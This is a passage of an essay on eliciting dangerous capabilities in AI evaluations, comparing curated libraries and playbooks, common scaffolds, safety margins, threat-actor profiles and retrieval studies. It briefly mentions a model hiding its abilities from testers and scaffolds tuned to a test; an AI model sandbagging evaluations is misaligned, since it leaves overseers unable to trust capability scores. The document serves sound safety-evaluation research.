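### When to stop looking for a better set-up

If every score is a lower bound, evaluators could spend years improving the library and still not know the model's limit. METR's closing declaration, that the evaluators know of no easy large improvement, lets them stop, and they could sign it without building a library that would take specialists a year. But the declaration depends on what they know, so a team without any biologists might honestly sign it because nobody on the team realises that a useful collection already exists. METR's suggestion that a second team try to beat the result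 would help if that team knows the field better.

Barnett and Thiergart offer a different stopping point for misuse, where the only abilities that matter are those that people can elicit. Evaluators would need to elicit more from the model than attackers can, which is a lower bar than finding the best possible set-up. Barnett and Thiergart think this is feasible against amateurs who lack resources and expertise. They are much less confident about states, whose abilities are largely secret, and they expect current evaluations to miss important threats or under-elicit models anyway.

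Evaluators can also limit the search by cost. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the first results are inconclusive or indicate a possible risk. Evaluators might then build a library for a model that scores 35% against a threshold of 50%, but not for one that scores 5%. This saves a lot of work, but the Naptime result shows that it can miss a capable model, since GPT-4 Turbo's original score was also 5%. The institute adds that if an attacker could put more resources into improving performance than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for the difference when they interpret the score.

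In its review, AI Lab Watch agrees with OpenAI that evaluations give lower bounds, but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". It argues that adding a conservative safety margin to the scores would supply the upper bound, and criticises OpenAI for not mentioning one. The bound would be only as good as the margin, but evaluators would not have to search for the perfect set-up. If libraries and playbooks raised every model's score by about the same amount, evaluators could measure the gain on a few models and add it to the other models' scores. If the gains varied widely, a single margin would be too small for some models and needlessly strict for others.

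## The case for a common, general-purpose set-up

People who favour a common set-up want to give every model the same test and the same general-purpose software. Any difference between two scores then comes from the models or from chance.

### Comparing models, dates and laboratories

Developers often decide how thoroughly to test a new model by comparing it with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, calls this a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer may be able to skip slower and more expensive tests.

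Suppose last year's model scored 40% with a web browser and a command line, and this year's scores 48% with the same tools plus a specialist library. The model may have improved by eight points, or it may have got slightly worse while the library more than made up for it. Nobody can tell without running one of the models again with the other's tools. Similarly, if another laboratory's model scores 45% with a different library, neither laboratory knows whose model is more capable.

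The Frontier Model Forum therefore counts consistent prompting as good practice, and warns that results are hard to compare when developers implement the same benchmark differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI recommends a standardised scaffold for comparing models, and adds that fitting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test. NIST similarly suggests standardising what agents may use on each benchmark, which also makes cheating easier to catch.

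### Whether the score belongs to the model

When a model is tested with a custom library, its score reflects both the model and the library, so a change in the score may come from the library. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, objects more generally to reporting a single score for the model, harness and environment together without showing what each contributed.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, measured how much the harness alone can affect results. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice with each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no way to recover from errors. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

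| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |

A different model comes first under each harness. The order is uncertain, though, because Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 in the middle column by only half a percentage point, or one extra success in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which makes the harness look more important. The gains in the last column are larger and more convincing.

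Supporters of a common set-up would respond by using one harness for every model. Zhang and colleagues accept this as one of two valid methods (the other is to vary both the model and the harness, and report the effect of each). But they point out that the ranking of models then holds only under the chosen harness.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how serious this limit is, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between models:

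reliability = *M* / (*M* + *MT*/*t* + *MS*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *MT* is the variance from some models suiting some tasks, *MS* is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance. The test has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by *t* but does not change *MS*/*s*. With a single common scaffold, *s* is 1, so the error from *MS* is not reduced.

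On the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied most closely, each with two or three scaffolds, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A common set-up can therefore show which model does better in that set-up much more dependably than it can show which is better in general.

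Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they tested. Starace cites a similar result from Ndzomga (2026), who compared 33 scaffolds and found that the order of models stayed stable while their scores became harder to predict. This matters because a developer has to decide whether a model has reached a fixed capability threshold, and knowing that it beat last year's model isn't enough to decide that.

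### How good the common software is

A common set-up would be a poor choice if it held most models back. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for using its own general software instead of commercial coding products such as Claude Code and Codex, which it considers almost certainly better. It suggests testing models with both.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes such a comparison. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each set-up produced the longer time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat a METR scaffold that proposes and rates several actions in only 14.5% of samples.

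METR expects to repeat the comparison as new models appear. This seems a sensible way to defend a common set-up, because testers can use that set-up for every model and spend money on specialised software only for occasional checks. However, METR's set-up wasn't quite common, because it used a different scaffold for each model, and preliminary results suggested that each model did better with its own. The coding products also supplied better software rather than specialist documents, so the comparison is weak evidence about document libraries.

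### Cost, ageing and reproduction

General-purpose elicitation already takes a lot of work. METR hoped in 2024 that a small team could run its whole protocol in about a month for a few million dollars. In its later work on time horizons, according to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest. A curated library would also take specialists' time, and a developer that tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks would need one for each.

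Custom set-ups also become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which can go stale as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was close to its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness reset the context. When they tried the same harness on the newer Claude Opus 4.5, they found that the assumption behind this fix had gone stale. A playbook written around one model's weaknesses could become outdated for the same reason.

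A library also goes out of date because researchers keep publishing. If testers update it, they have to rerun last year's model to compare it with the new one, but a library they don't update gradually stops resembling what users have.

Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test that uses a hazardous library. Zhang and colleagues want every score to come with a "harness card" that lists the tools, retrieval rules, limits on time and steps, and similar details. Another team could rebuild a plain scaffold from this card. A card could also describe a hazardous library in general terms, but the other team would need the documents themselves to check the score, and every extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

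### Testing simply and adding a margin

Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to elicit more from a model than attackers can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers a similar rule, under which evaluators would put in more effort than an attacker would, but finds it probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. Supporters of a common set-up would instead use reasonable general-purpose software and add a safety margin.

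METR set out the steps in its 2024 example protocol. Evaluators run the model, combine the results into one score, adjust the score for what further elicitation might add, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold. METR suggested a score with a continuous scale, partly so that people could express the margin in the same units. It sorted tasks into levels, with each level's tasks taking a person about four times as long as those of the level below. Adding up the model's average success rate at each level gives *L*, and the score in hours is:

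*H* = 4^*L* / 60

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and 0% on all higher levels, has an *L* of 3.34 and a score of about 1.7 hours. If later elicitation raised *L* by 0.5, the score would double to about 3.4 hours. A fixed margin in *L* therefore multiplies the score in hours by a fixed factor.

To estimate how large the adjustment should be, METR (2024) built a series of agents, each with one improvement over the last. It started with GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, then used the versions OpenAI had released. Next, it kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold, first by adding tools and finally by adding a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. METR ran the agents on 195 tasks it hadn't used in development. OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points. METR's scaffold improvements added another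 8, but this second gain was not statistically significant.

METR said these estimates could be too high or too low. It had picked tasks whose difficulty made them likely to show differences between the agents, which may have exaggerated the gains. But it had left out several obvious techniques, and the tasks didn't focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI might have left more room for easy improvement. In the overview of its resources, METR therefore promises only "very approximate estimates" of later performance. None of the agents had a curated library.

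### Forecasting the gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures all such improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a new tool does as well as one trained with five times as much compute but without the tool, the tool's gain is 5. The paper proposes tracking how the best gains grow over time, to help developers set margins. It also notes that a single improvement often helps only on a narrow range of tasks. A chemistry library might help a lot on chemistry questions and not at all on others, in which case its average gain would be of little use to someone testing for chemical weapons.

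Eli and Joel, two researchers working on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to forecast how compute-equivalent gains would grow and concluded that there wasn't enough data. They called for experiments on how different improvements combine, and for direct tests on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities rather than continued reliance on compute-equivalent gains and an average task.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted scores directly. For SWE-bench Verified, it counted results from a simple scaffold as "low" elicitation and results from the stronger set-ups on the public leaderboard as "high". It predicted that scores would reach 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high by January 2026, a margin of 33 points. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it predicted 55% and 66%, a margin of only 11 points.

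The first forecast seems to have been far off. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, reports that it scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold. The survey's best result for Opus 4 or 4.5 with a more elaborate scaffold is 77.6%. These may not be exactly the set-ups the forecasters had in mind, but a 33-point margin would have been far too strict. But the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, so a one-point margin would have been far too small for it.

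### Measuring the gain on a sample

People who want tests to include domain material reply that developers can't work out how large the margin should be without running some tests with the material. Developers don't always explain the margins they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its treatment of later improvements, because its framework mentions a "safety buffer" without giving the improvements or forecasts it is based on. Experiments with playbooks also suggest that the gains differ widely between fields, so each field may need its own margin.

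Supporters of a common set-up can accept most of this and still not want a library in every test, since including one in some tests might be enough. The Frontier Model Forum thinks developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate gains when a new model is only slightly more capable, but that larger jumps may need more experiments. It also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time.

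Zhang and colleagues' harness experiment gives an idea of how well this could work. Suppose a developer had measured the gain from the full harness on GPT-5.4 alone and set a margin of 8.5 points. That margin would have been exactly right for Kimi K2.6 but 4.5 points too small for GLM-5.1. Measuring two models is much better than measuring one because it gives some idea of whether the gain varies between models. The smallest design that Zhang and colleagues consider valid tests two models with two harnesses each, and the same design would work if each model were tested with and without a library instead. If the two gains are far apart, the developer could use the larger one as the margin or test more models.

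Running fewer tasks could free up some of the money. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of their nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and still rank models acceptably. The full set costs more than $47,000.

Sampling seems a good answer for a series of similar models in a field that already has a library. It is much weaker for the first model of a new kind, or for a field without a library, because there are no earlier measurements to draw on.

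### Marking answers and producing them

Some of the disagreement arises because "comparable" can mean either that models were tested with the same set-up or that their answers were scored the same way. A retrieval corpus changes how a model produces its answers, but the scoring can stay the same. Scoring is the only thing that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to hold constant in every comparison.

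A developer can therefore run the same tasks twice, once with the common set-up and once with a library, and report both scores. The common score remains comparable with other models and earlier years, and the difference between the two scores measures the gain from the library, which is needed to set a margin. This removes most of the objection about comparability, which applies only if the library run replaces the common one. Several laboratories could also share one library and use it to compare their models, although any fixed set-up will suit some models better than others.

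Running the test both with and without the library doesn't reduce the cost of building the library or make it easier for outsiders to check. The developer still has to choose which score to compare with the threshold. If only the score with the library crosses the threshold, the choice depends largely on whether the people the developer is worried about could get and use such a library.

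## The case for matching the set-up to a stated actor

The third view is that testers should give the model only what a specified type of person or group could plausibly obtain. A specialist's private notes would belong in a test of what specialists could do with the model, but not in a test of what beginners could do.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, wants American agencies to develop tests of this kind. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the actor's position to a ladder in front of a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor, and the rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials and staff. AI can add a missing rung, which may be decisive for a trained expert but useless to a beginner who lacks all the others. CSIS therefore recommends comparing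 what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. The EU's Code of Practice similarly calls on companies to match the capabilities of potential misuse actors.

### Describing the actor

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field, and their computing resources, which they need for demanding methods such as running several copies of a model together.

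These advantages don't always go together. A programmer who has never repaired a clock could build a good search system for repair manuals but wouldn't know which manuals to trust, so a test meant to represent the programmer might combine excellent software with an unsorted pile of manuals. A clockmaker who can't program would know the manuals and could probably write a playbook, but would need ready-made software to run it. A test for that case might combine a very good playbook with an ordinary agent.

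The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks a model could help with, and the harm itself. The institute's guidance on chemical and biological misuse gives three examples of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a PhD or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. It suggests comparing them by scientific experience, available time, access to materials, and ability to use AI models, including whether they could build tools or fine-tune a model on private data. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a state might use it differently.

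Testers who have a profile of the actor must still decide which documents to include. A beginner could clearly obtain a free playbook from a public website. It is harder to judge whether the beginner could get access to an expensive database or persuade an expert to share notes.

### Standing in for the actor

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a way to judge whether testers have done enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the method "human-bounding elicitation". The testers take the place of the people who might misuse the model. If the testers have more labour and skill than those people, their best result is a reasonable upper limit on what those people could achieve. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more members than there are such terrorists,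 and each member is probably more skilled. (Redwood treats the possibility that the model itself hides its abilities as a separate problem.)

The same comparison applies to a curated library. If ten specialists spend a month building one and the model still fails, an amateur with a weekend to spend will very probably fail too. But if the model succeeds, the testers have learned much less about the amateur, who may have no way to get a library like that.

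Redwood wants a stand-in who is at least as dangerous as the real person, which is in some tension with the rule of giving the model "no more" than the actor could obtain. Using such a stand-in makes a low score reassuring, but it can make a high score overstate the danger from the real person. Testers could start with a generous set-up and stop if the model stays below the threshold. If the model crosses it, they could remove material until the set-up fits the actor. This approach makes most sense when a library already exists.

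Testers may also have fewer resources than the actor, especially if the actor is a state. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that teams testing safeguards make up the difference with more access to the model or by dividing a complex task into parts. A developer could use a library in the same way, by giving a team without specialists a playbook written by specialists.

The comparison becomes harder if people keep improving their tools after the test. Redwood thinks a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and that this community might make a model with published weights much more dangerous over time. Its partial answer for lone attackers is that testers can stay ahead of them by reading the same published research. Developers would then need to repeat the test as methods improve, but retesting helps much less once a model's weights are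 public.

### What the model adds

A high score with a library doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to assess marginal risk against the tools that actors already have, including existing AI models. If a person could use the library without the new model, the comparison group needs the library too.

Suppose researchers ask 400 amateurs to diagnose faults in antique clocks and divide them at random into four groups of 100. Everyone can search the web. Some groups also get a model, a library of repair manuals, or both. These invented figures give the share of faults that each group diagnoses correctly:

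| | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 20% | 50% |
| With the model | 35% | 60% |

The library alone accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points between 20% and 60%, so anyone who compares only those two scores will credit the model with too much. If amateurs can easily get the library, the model adds 10 points (60% against 50%). If they can't, it adds 15 points (35% against 20%), and the 60% score describes a situation that won't arise. In this example, the library raises the total but reduces the model's contribution from 15 points to 10.

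Now suppose the manuals run to thousands of pages of technical German, so that amateurs with only the library diagnose 22% of the faults. The other three figures stay the same. For people who have the library, the model now adds 38 points, because it can read manuals that they can't. A test of the model without the library would show a gain of only 15 points. The case for including a library is strongest when the actor can obtain it but can't make much use of it alone.

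A simple calculation separates the two situations. If *N* is the score with neither, *L* with only the library, *M* with only the model and *B* with both, then

interaction = *B* − *L* − *M* + *N*

The result is −5 points in the first version, where the library and the model partly substitute for each other, and +23 points in the second, because each makes the other more useful.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing the score of people with AI by the score of people without it. The people without AI should still have web search, documentation and other resources they would normally use. In the first version of the clock example, the ratio is 3 if only the group with the model gets the library, but 1.2 if both groups do. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds and someone with the model does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues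 treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. However, a ratio can hide the size of the change, since rises from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the AI without a person. If the model and library together diagnosed 58% of the clock faults unaided, the amateurs would add very little to the group's 60%, and testers could get almost the same answer without recruiting anyone. If the model and library managed only 30%, a test without people would badly understate what the combination could do. The paper's minimum design has three groups (people, AI, and people with AI). It has no group with a curated library, but the paper lists retrieval among the conditions that researchers should specify in advance and, where possible, vary.

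The comparison should also include older models. If amateurs with the library reach 57% using a free model released last year, the new model adds only three points, and evaluators have good reason not to attribute the whole 60% to it.

### Who writes the library

Much of the disagreement about beginners depends on who can write a good library or playbook. If only experts can, beginners won't have one, and a test of what beginners can do should leave it out. That argument is weaker if experts share their work or a capable model can write one.

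People already share playbooks on a large scale in ordinary work. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that one marketplace lists more than 2 million agent skills, four times as many as six months earlier, and that people reuse them largely by copying and editing the files. One author can reach many users this way. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examined 138,000 skill files and found that a single contributor had supplied 17,284 of them.

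Most of this is fairly routine software work, such as debugging and documentation. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) finds that software engineers still need ways to package work that depends heavily on context. Medicine is a better comparison for specialist fields, and few skills are available there. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) found 557 skills by 233 contributors, five of whom had written a third of the total. Most were for patients, not clinicians. The most popular had 230 installs, compared with 6,100 for the most popular skill of any kind on the same platform.

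Experts in a hazardous field have much stronger reasons than doctors to keep their methods private, so public marketplaces may be a poor guide to what an attacker could find. But a playbook can be dangerous without being popular, since one willing expert or one leak might be enough to give a beginner access to it.

A weak model may not be able to use a playbook it is given. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models public playbooks that worked well for stronger ones. In six of eight tests, the weaker models did worse with the playbook than without it. The researchers think the stronger models filled in steps that the playbooks left out, such as checking a finished spreadsheet, while the weaker models skipped them.

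They then had a strong model rewrite the playbooks. Software compared the strong model's successful runs with the weak model's attempts and added to the instructions the steps the weak model had missed. It repeated this up to six times and kept the version that did best on separate validation tasks.

| Weak model | Task | No playbook | Public playbook | Rewritten playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
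| GPT-4.1-mini | Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Treasury documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

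The rewritten playbook did best every time, but it usually beat having no playbook by only 1.5 to 8.7 points. The one exception was GPT-4.1-mini's 33-point gain on spreadsheets. The 1.5-point gain, on the Treasury documents, amounts to a single task out of 70. Still, a beginner would do better with a rewritten playbook than with the public version, and no human expert had to do the rewriting.

Other research goes further and has models write playbooks from scratch. Li and colleagues found no average benefit from playbooks that models wrote for themselves, but Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, let their models learn from practice. A model attempts a set of tasks, and a second component records its failures and successful strategies in a wiki, an idea the researchers took from Karpathy. A third component uses the wiki to propose a change to the playbook, and the system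 keeps the change only if it raises the score on validation tasks. During the final test, the model sees the playbook but not the wiki.

Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 29.9% across five benchmarks without playbooks and 47.4% with playbooks it had made itself. The much larger Qwen-3.6-27B scored 39.4% without playbooks. The smaller model sometimes scored even higher with the larger one's playbooks. On spreadsheets, it scored 24.3% without a playbook, 33.6% with its own and 50.5% with one from Qwen-3.6-27B.

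A stronger model didn't always write a better playbook, though. On mathematics, Gemma-4-31B scored 73.1% with playbooks from the much smaller Qwen-3.5-4B and only 56.7% with its own. But Qwen-3.5-4B's spreadsheet playbooks cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%, partly because they contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses. Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering a useful procedure and carrying it out are different abilities. Testers who want to know what a beginner could get from a particular weak model therefore need to try the playbook on that model.

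*SkillAdam* (2026) also tested GPT-5.4-mini with unmodified playbooks that the system had developed with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini achieved 81.3% of the larger model's score on average. That figure includes tasks it could have done without the playbooks, so it doesn't measure how much the playbooks helped.

Tang et al. and Lan et al. both relied on practice tasks with known answers. Lan et al. also needed a strong model that could solve the tasks, and someone who already has a strong model that can do the job has less need for a weak one. Lan et al. also found that rewritten instructions do little for a weak model that lacks the underlying ability.

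The need for known answers probably matters most. A computer can mark a spreadsheet in seconds and can often check whether a program works, so models may be able to replace expert authors fairly soon in fields that resemble software. CSIS attributes AI's rapid progress in cybersecurity partly to how easily developers can check results during training. Where checking an answer takes a laboratory or a specialist, a beginner can't easily tell whether a model has written a good playbook or a plausible bad one, so there is still a good argument for leaving expert material out of tests about beginners in those fields.

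### Choosing the wrong actor

Testers have to guess what malicious actors know and what resources they have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate an actor's time, facilities or rare expertise, and that realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical. Governments have better information about some of these actors, and the institute suggests that governments supply threat profiles to developers. Outsiders would have trouble checking a profile based on secret information.

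The volunteers in a trial may also be poor substitutes for the actor. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most such studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI. A more varied group would be better, but researchers would need far more participants to get reliable results for each kind of person.

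Even when researchers name an actor, their materials may suit a different one. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary with general scientific knowledge but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. They acknowledge that their prompts draw on expert-curated benchmarks, so their results describe a beginner with some expert help.

Profiles can become outdated quickly. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level tasks in 2025. A 2023 profile of what a beginner could do with AI would have been badly wrong two years later. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argued that tests should take more account of how attackers behave and what their methods cost, which still seems right. It also judged that models used as cybersecurity assistants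 posed only a moderate risk, but those models were far weaker than today's. Testers would need to date each profile and revise it when better models, libraries or playbooks appear.

A developer could also choose an actor who makes the test easy to pass. A test that assumes a beginner with a web browser needs almost no added material, and the model will probably score lower than it would with an expert's library. There are legitimate reasons to study beginners, and UK AISI commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants, because little was known about attackers below expert level. But a reassuring result for beginners doesn't show that a model is safe with other actors. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used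 advanced AI agents in their operations.

Testing for several actors would make this kind of excuse harder, and so would publishing the choice of actor. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Developers would explain which threat a test is about, what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how they elicited the model's performance, and what happened under other test conditions. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer would show them to an independent body and include its statement in the report. Readers could then see that a developer had tested only for beginners and ask for a test with expert material. But the standard covers reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could follow it fully and still choose the wrong actor.

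## How much retrieval raises weaker models

On ordinary subjects such as medicine and chemistry, a reference library has sometimes raised a weaker model's score to that of a much larger model without one. In other experiments, the library made little difference or lowered the score. The gains tend to be largest when the library contains facts the model doesn't know and the model is good enough to use them.

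Researchers have hoped for years that retrieved documents could make up for a model's small size. Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020, using passages from Wikipedia. Two later systems, RETRO and Atlas, used language models trained to work with retrieved passages. According to *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025), this work showed that fairly small models with huge document collections could outperform much larger models without one. Most newer experiments simply attach a document collection to an ordinary model, as anyone who downloads a model could do.

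### Catching up with a larger model

One way to compare the experiments is to ask how much of the gap between two models the library closes. If the weaker model scores *W* alone and *R* with retrieval, and the stronger model scores *S* alone, then

share of the gap closed = (*R* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

At 100%, the weaker model has reached the stronger one's unaided score.

*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions that doctors use to prepare for a cardiology exam, with and without retrieval from 123 guideline and textbook documents. All 14 models improved with retrieval, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 49.0% to 72.6%, four points below the 76.6% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored without retrieval.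 DeepSeek R1, the best model, gained only about one point.

The largest gain was 32.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. But without the library this model tended to pick answer "A", and retrieval removed that bias. An evaluator following METR's guidelines would probably have treated the bias as a spurious failure and fixed it even without the library, so only part of the gain should be attributed to the library.

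In radiology, *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa et al., 2025) tested 25 models on 104 questions. Average accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with an ordinary search, and 75% with software that researched each possible answer on the reference site Radiopaedia and compiled a report. Qwen 2.5 7B got 57 questions right alone, 61 with the ordinary search and 74 with the report, one more than the ten times larger Qwen 2.5 70B got alone. However, the small model had much more help than a corpus alone would give it, because stronger models had prepared the material. Mistral Large picked out the key concepts in each question, and GPT-4o-mini helped write the reports.

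*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,932 questions, with a collection of papers, patents, textbooks, databases and Wikipedia articles. On average, Llama 3.1 8B with the collection scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 70B without it, and GPT-4o with it scored slightly higher than o1, a reasoning model, without it. On college chemistry questions, however, the 8B model with the collection scored 52.2%, against 62.4% for the 70B model without it. The 8B model's higher average came from a large gain on open-ended tasks.

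Retrieval closed much less of the gap between the weaker and stronger models on harder general tests. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan et al., 2025) introduces CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, books, papers and educational text. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, standardised exams, graduate-level science and competition mathematics, retrieval from CompactDS raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 48.3% to 55.1%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.8% without retrieval.

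*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in medicine. The study tested five models with four libraries and four search methods on ten sets of questions. On multiple-choice exams, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.8% without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the library. An earlier medical benchmark, MIRAGE, had reported substantial gains, mostly from larger models. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports significant gains with textbooks, on one of the exams that Nourbakhsh and colleagues used.

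The table compares some of these results. Scores are out of 100.

| Subject | Weaker model | Alone | With retrieval | Stronger model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0 | 72.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.6 | 86% |
| Cardiology | Mistral Large 2 | 73.7 | 78.0 | GPT-4o, 80.9 | 60% |
| Radiology, ordinary search | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.8 | 58.7 | Qwen 2.5 70B, 70.2 | 25% |
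| Radiology, prepared report | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.8 | 71.2 | Qwen 2.5 70B, 70.2 | 106% |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4 | 30.7 | Llama 3.1 70B, 30.2 | 107% |
| Chemistry | GPT-4o | 42.0 | 50.7 | o1, 50.0 | 110% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 55.1 | Llama 3.3 70B, 68.8 | 33% |
| Medicine, best library | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | Llama 3.1 70B, 86.4 | None (score fell) |

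The two medical results for Llama 3.1 8B are less contradictory than they look. Retrieval can only slightly raise the score of a model that already gets 83% of the questions right, but it could lower that score a lot. The models had probably never seen the cardiology questions, which came from a paywalled question bank. Tarabanis and colleagues searched Google for the opening words of each question to check that it wasn't publicly available.

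### Having a library at all

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, show how much retrieval can help when the corpus contains information new to the model. They turned 40 Korean conference sessions on medicine and finance into a corpus of questions and answers, then tested six small models (2.4 to 9 billion parameters) on 115 separate questions about the sessions. Access to the corpus raised average accuracy from 23.1% to 74.8%. More than a third of the entries contained knowledge that neither of two leading models could produce unaided, so a much stronger model without the corpus would have struggled too.

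When Shin and Kim gave the models the finance collection for medical questions and vice versa, accuracy fell to 10.0%, less than half their accuracy with no documents. The models' gains from retrieval therefore didn't come just from having more text to read.

A partial library can provide most of the benefit. Ning and colleagues divided 264 million web documents into 12 roughly equal parts and tested five Qwen3 models on ordinary factual questions. On one set of questions, adding the first part let the models answer between 16% and 21% of the questions they had got wrong without documents. Adding the second part raised that share by only about three or four percentage points. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* reports a similar result with much smaller models. A typical model got 91% of its largest observed gain once the library held one token (roughly a word or part of a word) per model weight.

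Ning and colleagues also found that a 4-billion-parameter model with two parts of the collection beat an 8-billion-parameter model with one. Both models had documents, so this doesn't show that the smaller one could beat the larger one unaided.

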